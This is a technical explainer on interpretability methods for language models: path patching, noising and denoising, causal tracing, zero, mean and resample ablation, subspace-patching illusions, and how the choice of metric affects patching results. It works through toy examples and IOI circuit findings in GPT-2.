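Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. In a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, whose outputs are added to the residual stream, the output is

$$f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path through the network. Giving each appearance its own copy of the input produces

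$$f_1(f_0(x_4) + x_3) + f_0(x_2) + x_1$$

so a researcher can corrupt one path by changing one copy. For example, let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(z) = z^2$, with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. The clean output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Corrupting only $x_4$, the path through both layers, gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Corrupting the output of $f_0$ everywhere gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, because this also removes what $f_0$ adds directly to the output.

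| | Wang and colleagues | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they corrupt | Paths from one head to chosen receivers | Every path that the hypothesis calls unimportant |
| Expected result if the hypothesis is right | The behaviour gets worse | The output stays the same |
| How they isolate a path | Freeze the other heads | Give each path its own copy of the input |
| Treatment of MLP layers | Part of the direct path | Nodes like any others, if the researcher lists them separately |

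Both versions put corrupted values into a clean run, so both are noising. But Wang and colleagues test whether a path is needed, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues test whether the remaining paths are enough.

The second version can show which inputs a head uses, which a list of important heads would not reveal. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied induction heads in a small model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. According to the standard account, an induction head's value input carries only the token to be copied, directly from the embedding. Keeping only that direct path clean preserved 64.1% of the heads' effect on the model's loss. This rose to 86.2% when the paths through first-layer heads at the same token position were also kept clean, so the induction heads also read the token from those heads' outputs.

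### Mediation and calibration

Suppose that patching A changes the output C, and that B lies between them. A may act through B (mediation), or it may act on C directly while B reads A and amplifies or partly cancels its effect (calibration). Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the two can look identical when a researcher patches whole components, but that path patching can distinguish them.

The table compares three linear circuits in which A is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean prompt. In the first, another mediator, D, carries the part of A's effect that B does not carry.

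| Circuit | Effect of patching A | Effect of patching B | Effect of patching only the edge A → C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation: B = 0.6A, D = 0.4A, C = B + D | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Amplification: B = 0.6A, C = 0.4A + B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Cancellation: B = −0.5A, C = 1.5A + B | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Patching the edge from A to C can distinguish the first two circuits, but patching A or B cannot. In the third circuit, B's negative score already suggests cancellation, so the problem that Heimersheim and Nanda describe mainly affects components that amplify.

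The IOI circuit contains both mediation and cancellation. The name movers mediate the effect of the S-inhibition heads, which have little direct effect on the logits. Head 10.7 causes cancellation by reading the name movers' output and counteracting it.

Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which components the researcher includes as nodes. In Wang and colleagues' version, an effect that passes through an MLP layer still counts as direct. If an MLP layer amplifies or cancels a head's effect, the head's own score includes that change.

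### Freezing later heads

Freezing later heads also stops them from repairing the damage. In the earlier self-repair example, the name mover's noising effect would be 2 with the later heads frozen, instead of 0.6.

This explains how Wang and colleagues could find the name movers by noising, even though ordinary noising understates the importance of heads 9.6 and 9.9. When the other heads are frozen, both are among the three heads whose corruption lowers the logit difference most. To find the backup heads, they disabled the name movers, which reduced the logit difference by only 5%, then repeated the experiment and selected the eight heads with the largest direct effects.

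The same freezing makes a head look unimportant if it affects the output through later heads. An S-inhibition head scores close to zero on the path to the logits, even though corrupting it in an ordinary noising run does more damage than corrupting any name mover. Freezing is also incomplete, since the MLP layers and normalisation still change in run 3 and can hide part of a head's contribution.

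When the receiver is an earlier component, later heads can again change in response to the patch in run 4. If the researcher corrupts only the path from head 8.6 to the name movers' queries, the backup heads still receive a clean signal from head 8.6 and may compensate for the damaged name movers. Corrupting head 8.6's output everywhere would remove that signal too. A path can therefore have a low score because the model can perform the task through another route, even if the head at the start of the path is essential.

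Freezing also brings noising and denoising closer together when the receiver is the logits. Ignoring the MLP layers, a head's direct effect on the logit difference is approximately

$$\frac{u^\top (h - h')}{s}$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the head's clean and corrupted outputs, $u$ is the direction in the residual stream that favours "Mary" over "John", and $s$ is the final normalisation scale. The two directions differ only in $s$, which comes from a mostly clean run under noising and a mostly corrupted one under denoising. The large gap between head 9.9's ordinary noising and denoising scores must therefore come mainly from the way later components react.

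The direct effect measures what a head contributes directly to the answer. It does not predict what would happen if the head failed, because later heads could change their outputs in response to a real failure.

### Counting paths in the Nobel circuit

In the invented "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, head L0H0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and neuron L1N42 combines the two words to produce "Prize". Heimersheim and Nanda count the connections needed for noising and for denoising.

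| Connection | Denoising: restore it? | Noising everything else: leave it clean? |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobel" → L0H0 | Yes | Yes |
| L0H0 → L1N42 | No | Yes |
| "Peace" → L1N42 | Yes | Yes |

The difference comes from the connection L0H0 → L1N42. In both runs, the head receives a clean "Nobel" and computes the right output. In the denoising run, that output reaches the neuron without a patch. In the noising run, if the researcher has corrupted the connection, a saved value from the random words replaces the output before it reaches the neuron.

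Denoising therefore has to restore only a cross-section of the circuit, whereas noising has to leave every connection in it alone.

The counts depend on which connections the researcher includes. Heimersheim and Nanda leave out the neuron's connection to the output. If it were included, noising would have to leave this fourth connection clean as well, and denoising could restore the behaviour through it alone.

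The asymmetry disappears if the researcher patches complete paths from input to output, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do. The circuit has two such paths, one from each word. Restoring both in a corrupted run gives them the clean prompt and every other path the corrupted one. Corrupting every other path in a clean run produces the same inputs, so the two experiments are identical. Noising and denoising a single path are still different experiments, because the other paths carry the clean prompt in the first and the corrupted prompt in the second.

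### Token positions and windows of layers

A researcher must also choose which token positions to patch. Wang and colleagues treat a head at each position as a separate node, and their 26 heads make up 1.1% of all such nodes. Zhang and Nanda instead patch each IOI head at all positions at once.

Which pathways a patch can affect depends on where the prompts diverge. In GPT-style models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so activations before the first changed token are identical in both runs and patching them has no effect. Zhang and Nanda's main IOI experiments change only the second "John", so only patches at the last few positions can have an effect. If all three names change, patching a head at every position also replaces its output near the start of the sentence, which may be unrelated to its role at the end.

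Patching several layers at once raises a similar problem. In their work on factual recall, Meng and colleagues restored windows of adjacent MLP layers and found a clear peak in the middle layers. Zhang and Nanda tested whether this peak reflected the layers' individual effects. In GPT-2 XL, they restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token, first in a window and then one layer at a time, and added up the single-layer effects over the same window. For example, for a window of five centred on layer 4, they added the effects of layers 2 to 6.

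| Window size | Peak of the joint effect divided by peak of the summed effects |
|---|---|
| 3 layers | 1.40 |
| 5 layers | 1.75 |
| 10 layers | 1.59 |

These ratios come from Meng and colleagues' original settings, which used random noise as the corruption and probability as the metric. Patching single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15. Across other metrics and corruptions, patching the window typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum, so using probability as the metric probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

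Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why patching a window of layers can have a larger effect than patching a single layer. After a single-layer patch, the next layers still receive a partly corrupted residual stream and add corrupted information of their own, which a window patch prevents. Several layers may also have to work together to produce an effect that none has alone.

Both explanations resemble an AND gate under denoising. Noising would give the opposite pattern, because the separate effects of an AND gate's two inputs would add up to 2 while their joint effect would be only 1. A noising version of the experiment could test this interpretation, but Zhang and Nanda patched only clean activations into corrupted runs. They recommend starting with single layers, using windows only when the individual effects are small, and attributing the result to the window as a whole.

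### Patching one direction within a component

A patch can also be smaller than a component. Models often seem to represent a feature as a direction across many neurons, so some researchers replace only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activation is

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{dest}} + \left(v^\top a_{\text{source}} - v^\top a_{\text{dest}}\right)v$$

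Makelov, Lange and colleagues found that such a patch can produce the intended answer through a pathway the unpatched model does not use (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, 2024). They call this an interpretability illusion.

Their toy network copies its input $x$. Its three hidden units hold $x$, 0 and $x$, and the output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first changes with the input but is disconnected from the output, because its weight is 0. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because its value is always 0.

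Patching the activation from a run on 5 into a run on 1 along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The third unit still holds 1. The output changes because the two runs differ in the disconnected first unit, and patching along $v$ carries part of that difference into the dormant second unit. The result therefore wrongly suggests that the network stores its input along $v$. Patching either the first or the second unit alone would have no effect.

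The same effect can occur in the hidden layer of a transformer's MLP, which usually has four times as many dimensions as the residual stream, so many directions within it never reach the stream. Makelov and colleagues looked for the direction that encodes which name came first in an IOI sentence in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it gives the desired answer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. At 0% the patch has no effect, and above 100% the other name tends to have the higher logit.

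| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching the learned direction in the MLP had a large effect, although replacing the whole activation had almost none. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of the effect in the MLP but made little difference in the residual stream. The "disconnected" part is only approximate in the residual stream, because Makelov and colleagues defined it there as the part that does not affect the name movers' queries. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect does not require the MLP to have learned anything about names.

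They found the same pattern when changing the facts that GPT-2 XL recalled. They expect it wherever an unused MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream, since the MLP can read the information and could also write it back. They recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, because no connection bypasses a patch there. If the patch covers a single token position, this is true only for information that has already reached that position.

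Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Geiger co-wrote both papers. The reply argues that ordinary activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good explanation may include a disconnected part. In the toy network, the third unit is clearly the right answer, yet its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part. The reply calculates that removing this part lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8.

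The direction that remains after that calculation, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of exactly 5, so the third unit passes the test after all. But the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also passes. The toy network has only one output, so every direction that affects it has the same remaining part after rescaling. The example therefore can't show whether the test works in a real model.

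The reply's criticism of the experiments is stronger. In the factual recall test, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so each may only produce one particular answer. Wu and colleagues say researchers should train on many examples and test on new ones. Makelov and colleagues themselves report that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset.

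Wu and colleagues also object to using logit difference as the metric for the IOI result. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the other name 0.495, lowering the first to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction. Wu and colleagues found similar rates, about 4% and 70%, and interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues consider the 46.7% fall in logit difference large for one component. Both accounts still imply that this MLP has little to do with name position in the unpatched model, but a researcher who saw only the 46.7% might have added it to the circuit.

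## The choice of corrupted input

Patching can only show the effects of differences between two prompts, so the corrupted prompt determines which properties of the input an experiment can trace. For example, to find heads that track name position, researchers need pairs of sentences in which the names swap places. The same heads can appear essential under one corruption and irrelevant under another.

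### Corrupting the IOI sentence

The clean sentence names John, then Mary, then John again, and the right answer is "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to change these names. The last column gives the logit difference after Wang and colleagues noised the four S-inhibition heads by replacing their outputs with those from the changed sentences. Three of these results appeared earlier.

| Change | Names in order | Right answer | What differs from the clean sentence | Logit difference |
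|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | John, Mary, John | Mary | Nothing | 3.55 |
| Rename both people | Alice, Bob, Alice | Bob | The names | 2.45 |
| Exchange the names everywhere | Mary, John, Mary | John | The indirect object's name, but not its position | 1.77 |
| Exchange the first two names | Mary, John, John | Mary | The indirect object's position, but not its name | −0.99 |
| Exchange the roles | John, Mary, Mary | John | The indirect object's name and position | −3.16 |
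| Remove the duplication | John, Mary, Alice | None | Whether any name occurs twice | Not reported |
| Replace every name separately | Alice, Bob, Charlie | None | All of these properties | Not reported |

Heimersheim and Nanda give "Mary, John, Mary" as their example of moving the names without changing the subject, but Mary becomes the subject in that sentence. "Mary, John, John" fits their description.

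Wang and colleagues found that two separate contributions explain these results fairly well:

$$LD \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

$P$ is 1 if the heads carry the original position of the repeated name and −1 if they carry the opposite position. $T$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The average error is 7% of the clean logit difference. A researcher who only renamed the people would see the smaller contribution and might conclude that these heads matter little.

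A corrupted prompt can be informative even when it produces the same answer as the clean prompt. Exchanging the first two names, for example, leaves "Mary" as the right answer, so the normalised score would have a denominator close to zero. Yet patching the S-inhibition heads makes the model favour "John". In the source sentence, these heads steer attention away from the second name, which is "John". In the clean sentence the second name is "Mary", so the same signal steers attention away from the right answer.

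The choice matters even more for the duplicate token and induction heads, which supply information to the S-inhibition heads. Patching these earlier heads lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did when the corrupted sentences had the repeated name in a different position, but less than 8% as much when they had different names in the same positions.

### Changing different names in a denoising sweep

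Zhang and Nanda show the same dependence under denoising. They restored the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time, averaged the results over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. In one experiment they swapped the roles by changing only the third name. In another they kept the third name and replaced the first two with unrelated ones, as in "Alice, Bob, John". The table lists the heads they detected using the logit difference as the metric.

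| Class | Third name changed | First two names changed |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Negative name movers | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Induction heads | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Duplicate token heads | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Zhang and Nanda leave out the duplicate token and induction heads with less distinct attention patterns, so the totals are smaller than in the full circuit.

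When only the third name changes, "Mary" and "John" both still appear earlier in the sentence, so restoring an S-inhibition head can shift the name movers' attention from one to the other. When the first two names change, "Mary" no longer appears in the prompt, so redirecting attention cannot bring it back. Restoring a name mover's saved output can still bring it back, because that output already contains "Mary".

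This supports the earlier explanation of why the S-inhibition heads have low denoising scores on prompts with unrelated names. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several tokens because each sweep alone would miss a major part of the circuit.

### Narrow and wide changes

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, used to find relevant components one at a time, from confirmatory patching, used to test a proposed circuit by patching many components at once. They recommend narrow changes to the prompt for exploration and wide ones for confirmation.

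The AND gate shows why narrow changes help with exploration. If the corrupted prompt changes both inputs, noising finds both but denoising finds neither. If it changes only one, noising and denoising both find that input and give the other a score of zero.

A narrow change therefore makes denoising more sensitive and noising less so. This matches the advice of Heimersheim and Nanda, who describe denoising as typically too insensitive and noising as typically too sensitive. Closer prompts also tend to reduce the interaction between a component and its bypass. The researcher can then repeat the sweep for each of the other properties to learn which component carries which property. A combined sweep under a wide corruption would show only that all of these components matter.

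A narrow change can also hide redundancy, as in the OR gate when only one input changes and the output stays the same.

Confirming a circuit requires the opposite, a corrupted prompt that changes every property the circuit is supposed to supply. The usual test corrupts everything outside the proposed circuit and checks that the behaviour survives. Any property that the corrupted prompt leaves unchanged is still available outside the circuit, so the test cannot show whether the circuit needs to supply it. For example, suppose a proposed IOI circuit omits the duplicate token and induction heads. It would probably pass if the corrupted prompts used new names but kept the same pattern of repetition, because the omitted heads would carry almost the same signal as before. It should fail if the corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, because no name would be repeated and the signal would be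 gone.

### Causal tracing is denoising

Researchers can also corrupt the input without writing a second prompt. In causal tracing, Meng and colleagues did this by adding random numbers from a normal distribution to the vectors that represent the subject of a sentence, a method often called Gaussian noise corruption. Causal tracing is a form of denoising, although the word "noise" can suggest noising. It runs the model on the clean input, on the corrupted input, and on the corrupted input again with some activations restored from the clean run.

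1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its internal states.
2. Run it on the same sentence with noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle".
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one state to its clean value.

The effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the patched run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The noise only creates the corrupted input, and the patch copies clean activations into the corrupted run. The noising version would copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean run.

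Meng and colleagues applied this method to 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. They used noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors and drew ten noise samples for each prompt. The average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring only the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 percentage points.

To see which components produced this effect, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. In another test, they restored a state while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers largely kept it. They concluded that the model's middle MLP layers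 retrieve facts about a subject when processing its last token.

The pattern also held with noise from other distributions, with the token after the subject corrupted as well, and in larger models with 6 and 20 billion parameters. But all these corruptions were random noise, so the experiments did not test whether an ordinary sentence about a different subject would give the same pattern.

### Gaussian noise against token replacement

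Zhang and Nanda made that comparison in 2023. They collected 145 pairs of factual prompts, with the two prompts in each pair having the same number of tokens but different answers. For token replacement, they used the other prompt in the pair as the corrupted input, and for Gaussian noise, they followed Meng and colleagues' procedure. In both cases they restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL, several layers at a time.

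The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but this peak was barely visible with token replacement. The peak under noise was two to five times higher across different numbers of patched layers, and it was higher for both probability and logit difference.

Each prompt served as the clean one in one experiment and the corrupted one in another. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising and left noising for future work. But because the prompts were interchangeable and used in both orders, the average noising and denoising effects must be equal when the metric is the logit difference. The weaker peak under token replacement would therefore also appear under noising. This argument does not apply to Gaussian noise, because a noisy input has no correct answer of its own.

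Token replacement sometimes produces sharper peaks than noise. When GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, solved addition and subtraction problems, token replacement gave peaks up to four times sharper, but for multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same results. Because the difference varies by task, researchers cannot correct older results by dividing them by a fixed factor.

The two methods also detected different heads in the IOI task when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the third name and measured the probability of the right answer.

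| Class | Token replacement | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Negative name movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Induction heads | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Duplicate token heads | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

With the logit difference as the metric, the two methods detected equal numbers of heads in the first four classes, so their results differ less for IOI than for factual recall.

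#### Does noise break the model?

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces inputs unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's components stop working normally. They call their evidence for this tentative.

Head 0.10 normally attends from the second "John" to the first and signals the repetition. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy vector directly, and under noise this attention pattern largely disappears. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, restoring the head's clean output appeared to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that the head helps.

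However, the negative score is weak evidence of a breakdown. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, duplicate token heads 0.1 and 0.10 also have slightly negative denoising scores, even though the corrupted prompts were ordinary sentences with unrelated names.

The other part concerns the name movers, which give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58 on clean prompts. When token replacement swaps the names' roles, they attend to "John" in the same way. Under noise, they divide their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on the first "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole normalised logit difference under token replacement (1.04) but only about half of it under noise (0.49).

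The name movers might also divide their attention in a model that works normally but lacks information about which name is repeated. Noise removes that information, whereas token replacement reverses it, so the comparison changes both the information and whether the input is ordinary. An ordinary sentence with the names "John, Mary, Alice" would be a fairer control because it also removes the repetition. If the name movers divided their attention there too, the split would not show that noise had disrupted them. The incomplete recovery is harder to explain by missing information alone, since the restored heads should supply what was lost, but it needs the same control.

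On the "greater than" task, noise gave scattered results. Zhang and Nanda write that the heads it detected mostly differed from those detected under token replacement. With probability as the metric, however, noise found three of the four heads that earlier work had also identified (6.9, 7.10 and 9.1, but not 8.11). The main problem in that case was that it also detected four other heads.

Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever a suitable prompt exists, and noise only where the tokens cannot be aligned. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that Gaussian noise was rarely used, and that with slightly weaker noise the model can still answer correctly, leaving nothing for a patch to restore. The 2023 comparison is mainly of historical interest, since its largest model had only 6 billion parameters, but it is still relevant to the claims about factual recall that came from causal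 tracing of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation, like noising, overwrites a component's output in a clean run, but the replacement need not come from a matched prompt. Zero ablation replaces the output with 0, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with its output on another prompt. Resample ablation is the same as noising when the other prompt is a matched corrupted prompt.

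Suppose a component outputs 11 on the clean prompt and 9 on the corrupted one. Each output is the average, 10, plus a deviation of 1 on the clean prompt or −1 on the corrupted one. Only the deviation distinguishes the prompts.

| Method | Replacement value | Change from the clean value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −11 |
| Mean ablation over both prompts | 10 | −1 |
| Noising | 9 | −2 |

Most of the change under zero ablation is unrelated to the difference between the prompts. Later layers may rely on the constant 10, so removing it could damage the answer even if the component distinguished the two prompts poorly or not at all. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice and suggest this kind of reliance as the reason.

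Mean ablation also depends on the choice of prompts, because the average keeps whatever is constant across them. Every IOI sentence repeats one name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the signal that there is a repetition, which is part of what the circuit has to compute. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They computed a separate average for each template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

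An average can also be a value that no prompt produces. If a component outputs 1 or −1 and a later layer squares that output, the result is always 1 on real prompts. The average output is 0, so mean ablation would change the result to 0, while resampling would leave it at 1. Mean ablation can also understate a component's effect, as it did for head 4.11 in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*.

Zero, mean and resample ablation all leave the bypass clean, so, like noising, they can understate the importance of redundant components. A component that scores low under all three may still score high under denoising.

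Some researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to read a variable from a model's activations, then ablate the single direction the probe uses. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that this often leaves the variable in place. If the activations contain it twice, as $(y, y)$, removing the first copy leaves $(0, y)$, and a newly trained probe can read the second. In one of Jiang's small models, a new probe's accuracy was 0.988 after the ablation, compared with 0.987 before. An ablation that leaves the variable in place cannot show whether the model needs it, whatever happens to the model's performance.

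### Difference and level

Patching and ablation can disagree even in a network without self-repair or any other interaction. Abdallah Khemais proves this for an idealised additive model in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*. Ablation here means deleting a component's contribution, as zero ablation does.

The model makes a yes-or-no decision based on the sign of a score,

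$$s(x) = b(x) + \sum_i c_i(x)$$

where $c_i$ is the contribution of component $i$ and $b$ is everything else. Let $x_A$ be a prompt with a positive score and $x_B$ one with a negative score. Patching component $i$ from $x_A$ into a run on $x_B$ changes the score by

$$c_i(x_A) - c_i(x_B)$$

Ablating it in the run on $x_B$ changes the score by

$$-c_i(x_B)$$

A patch therefore measures the difference between a component's contributions on two prompts, which Khemais calls its contrast, while an ablation measures its contribution on one prompt. Either measurement can be large while the other is small.

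In Khemais's construction, every component contributes 1 on $x_A$ and −0.5 on $x_B$, and the total score on $x_B$ is −1. With three components, $b$ has to be 0.5.

| Intervention in the run on $x_B$ | Calculation | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 | −1 | Negative |
| Patch any one component | 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 | 0.5 | Flips |
| Ablate any one component | 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 | −0.5 | Unchanged |
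| Ablate all three | 0.5 | 0.5 | Flips |

Every single patch flips the decision and no single ablation does.

Khemais attributes this to redundancy, but the same numbers produce the same effect with only one component. In that case, $b$ is −0.5, the score is again −1 on $x_B$, a patch raises it to 0.5, and an ablation raises it to −0.5. The results differ because the patch changes the component's contribution by 1.5, while the ablation changes it by only 0.5. Such a gap is therefore not evidence of redundancy, though redundancy can produce one in practice.

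A component can also affect the decision when ablated but not when patched. Suppose it contributes −2 on both prompts, while $b$ is 3 on $x_A$ and 1 on $x_B$, so the scores are 1 and −1. Patching the component changes nothing, but ablating it in the run on $x_B$ raises the score to 1 and flips the decision. A component that establishes that the answer should be a country could behave this way when both prompts ask for a country.

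Khemais does not cover mean ablation, but the same arithmetic applies. Replacing a contribution with the average of its values on $x_A$ and $x_B$ changes the score by half the contrast. In the three-component example, the change is 0.75, which is not enough to flip the decision. Mean ablation over the two prompts therefore measures the same quantity as patching, scaled by one half.

Noising and denoising a component both change the score by 1.5 in this model because the components' contributions are added together. But the score on $x_A$ is 3.5, so copying one component from $x_B$ lowers it only to 2 and the decision stays positive. If we recorded only whether the answer flipped, the two directions would appear to disagree, even though their effects are the same size.

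The proof assumes that each component adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by a number that depends on the prompt. It also assumes that removing one component leaves the others unchanged, which rules out self-repair. Finally, it assumes that the score is a linear function of the residual stream, which is not true in models such as GPT-2 because of their final normalisation.

Khemais tested the result on small transformers without a final normalisation, trained on an artificial lookup task. In one of them, patching the output of the first MLP layer changed the model's answer in 85% of cases. Ablating the weights that produce this output left 57% of the answers correct. This fits the predicted gap, but the ablation still spoiled 43% of answers, so the layer does not look dispensable.

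Khemais also ablated 39 sets of components across five networks and compared the results with the additive model's predictions. The predictions were less accurate where components interacted more strongly (rank correlation of −0.83 between interaction size and accuracy). Removing an attention head, for example, changes the input to the MLP in the same layer, so part of the measured effect comes from that MLP.

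## How the choice of metric changes the result

In Khemais's additive model, noising and denoising had equal effects on the score, but counting flipped answers made their effects appear different. Other metrics can also create such differences, because the same change in the logits may change the metric a lot or very little depending on the logits before patching.

### The metrics and what they leave out

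Let $z_t$ be the model's logit for token $t$, $r$ the right answer and $w$ a chosen wrong one. The model turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

| Metric | Formula | Changes that leave it the same | Where it flattens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | $z_r - z_w$ | Equal changes to both logits, and any change to other tokens | Nowhere |
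| Log probability | $\log P(r)$ | Equal changes to every logit | When $P(r)$ is close to 1 |
| Probability | $P(r)$ | Equal changes to every logit | When $P(r)$ is close to 0 or 1 |
| KL divergence | $\sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t) \log \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$ | Equal changes to every logit | Close to the clean run's output |
| Rank | Number of tokens with a higher logit than $r$ | Any change that moves no token past $r$ | Everywhere between jumps |

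Accuracy is 1 if the rank is 0, and 0 otherwise. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities in a run with those in the clean run. It is 0 when they match, so a denoising patch succeeds if it lowers the divergence.

The logit difference also equals $\log P(r) - \log P(w)$, since both tokens share the same softmax sum, which cancels. It therefore leaves out anything that adds the same amount to both logits. Suppose that "Mary", "John" and "the" have logits of 4, 0 and 3, and that no other token matters. A head that adds 1 to both names raises the probability of "Mary" from 72% to 87%, but the logit difference stays at 4. Zhang and Nanda consider this an advantage, because a head that promotes every name does not help the model choose between them.

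Heimersheim and Nanda plot several metrics for one patching experiment, in which GPT-2 medium completes "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer changes sharply near layer 15 and hardly changes elsewhere. Its probability rises sharply near layer 17 and then levels off, while the logit difference rises only modestly near layer 17. A researcher looking for the layer that matters most could therefore choose layer 15 or layer 17 from the same patched runs, depending on the metric.

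### An addition that looks like an OR gate

Suppose a model has only two possible answers and two components, A and B. Each component adds 2 to the logit difference (LD) when its activation is clean and 0 when it is corrupted, so LD is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Because there are only two answers, the probability of the correct one is $1/(1 + e^{-LD})$.

| Run | Logit difference | Probability |
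|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 0.98 |
| Noising A | 2 | 0.88 |
| Denoising A | 2 | 0.88 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0.50 |

Measured by logit difference, A has an effect of 2 in both directions, which is half of the gap. Measured by probability, noising A lowers the result by 0.10 (from 0.98 to 0.88), or 21% of the gap, while denoising A raises it by 0.38 (from 0.50 to 0.88), or 79% of the gap. The results for B are the same.

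Measured in probability, INT is 0.10 − 0.38 = −0.28. An OR gate would also produce a negative INT, but here the effects of A and B on the logit add. The interaction comes entirely from the curve that converts logits into probabilities. Once one component has raised the probability to 0.88, the other can raise it by at most 0.12.

If the corrupted prompt instead favours the wrong answer, with a logit difference of −4, then A and B each contribute 4. Noising A lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.50, and denoising A raises it from 0.02 to 0.50. The probability curve bends upwards below a logit difference of 0 and downwards above it. Over this symmetric range the two bends cancel, so both effects are 0.48, half of the gap.

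Noising and denoising can give a component the same score even when that score is inaccurate. Suppose four components each added 2 to the logit difference, together raising it over the same range, from −4 to 4. Each would account for 25% of the gap in logit difference. In probability, each would score only 10.5% in either direction, and the four scores would add up to 42%.

The apparent gate also depends on how confident the model is on the clean prompt. If the logit difference is −4 on the corrupted prompt and 0 on the clean prompt, and A and B each add 2, then noising A lowers the probability by 0.38 and denoising A raises it by 0.10, so the same addition now looks like an AND gate.

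The next table repeats the first two cases with other metrics and gives A's effect as a share of the gap.

| Metric | Noising, from 4 to 0 | Denoising, from 4 to 0 | Noising, from 4 to −4 | Denoising, from 4 to −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Probability | 21% | 79% | 50% | 50% |
| Log probability | 16% | 84% | 17% | 83% |
| KL divergence | 12% | 88% | 16% | 84% |

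Log probability and KL divergence still score noising and denoising differently when the corrupted logit difference is −4. Both metrics are steep when the right answer is unlikely and flat when it is likely, so they give more weight to the first step of a recovery under denoising than to the first step of a failure under noising.

Using the logit difference removes the interaction that the metric creates, but not the interaction within the network. For example, the noising and denoising scores of head 9.9 differ even though both are measured in logit difference. An INT value measured in probabilities therefore mixes the two kinds of interaction.

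### What changed when only the metric changed

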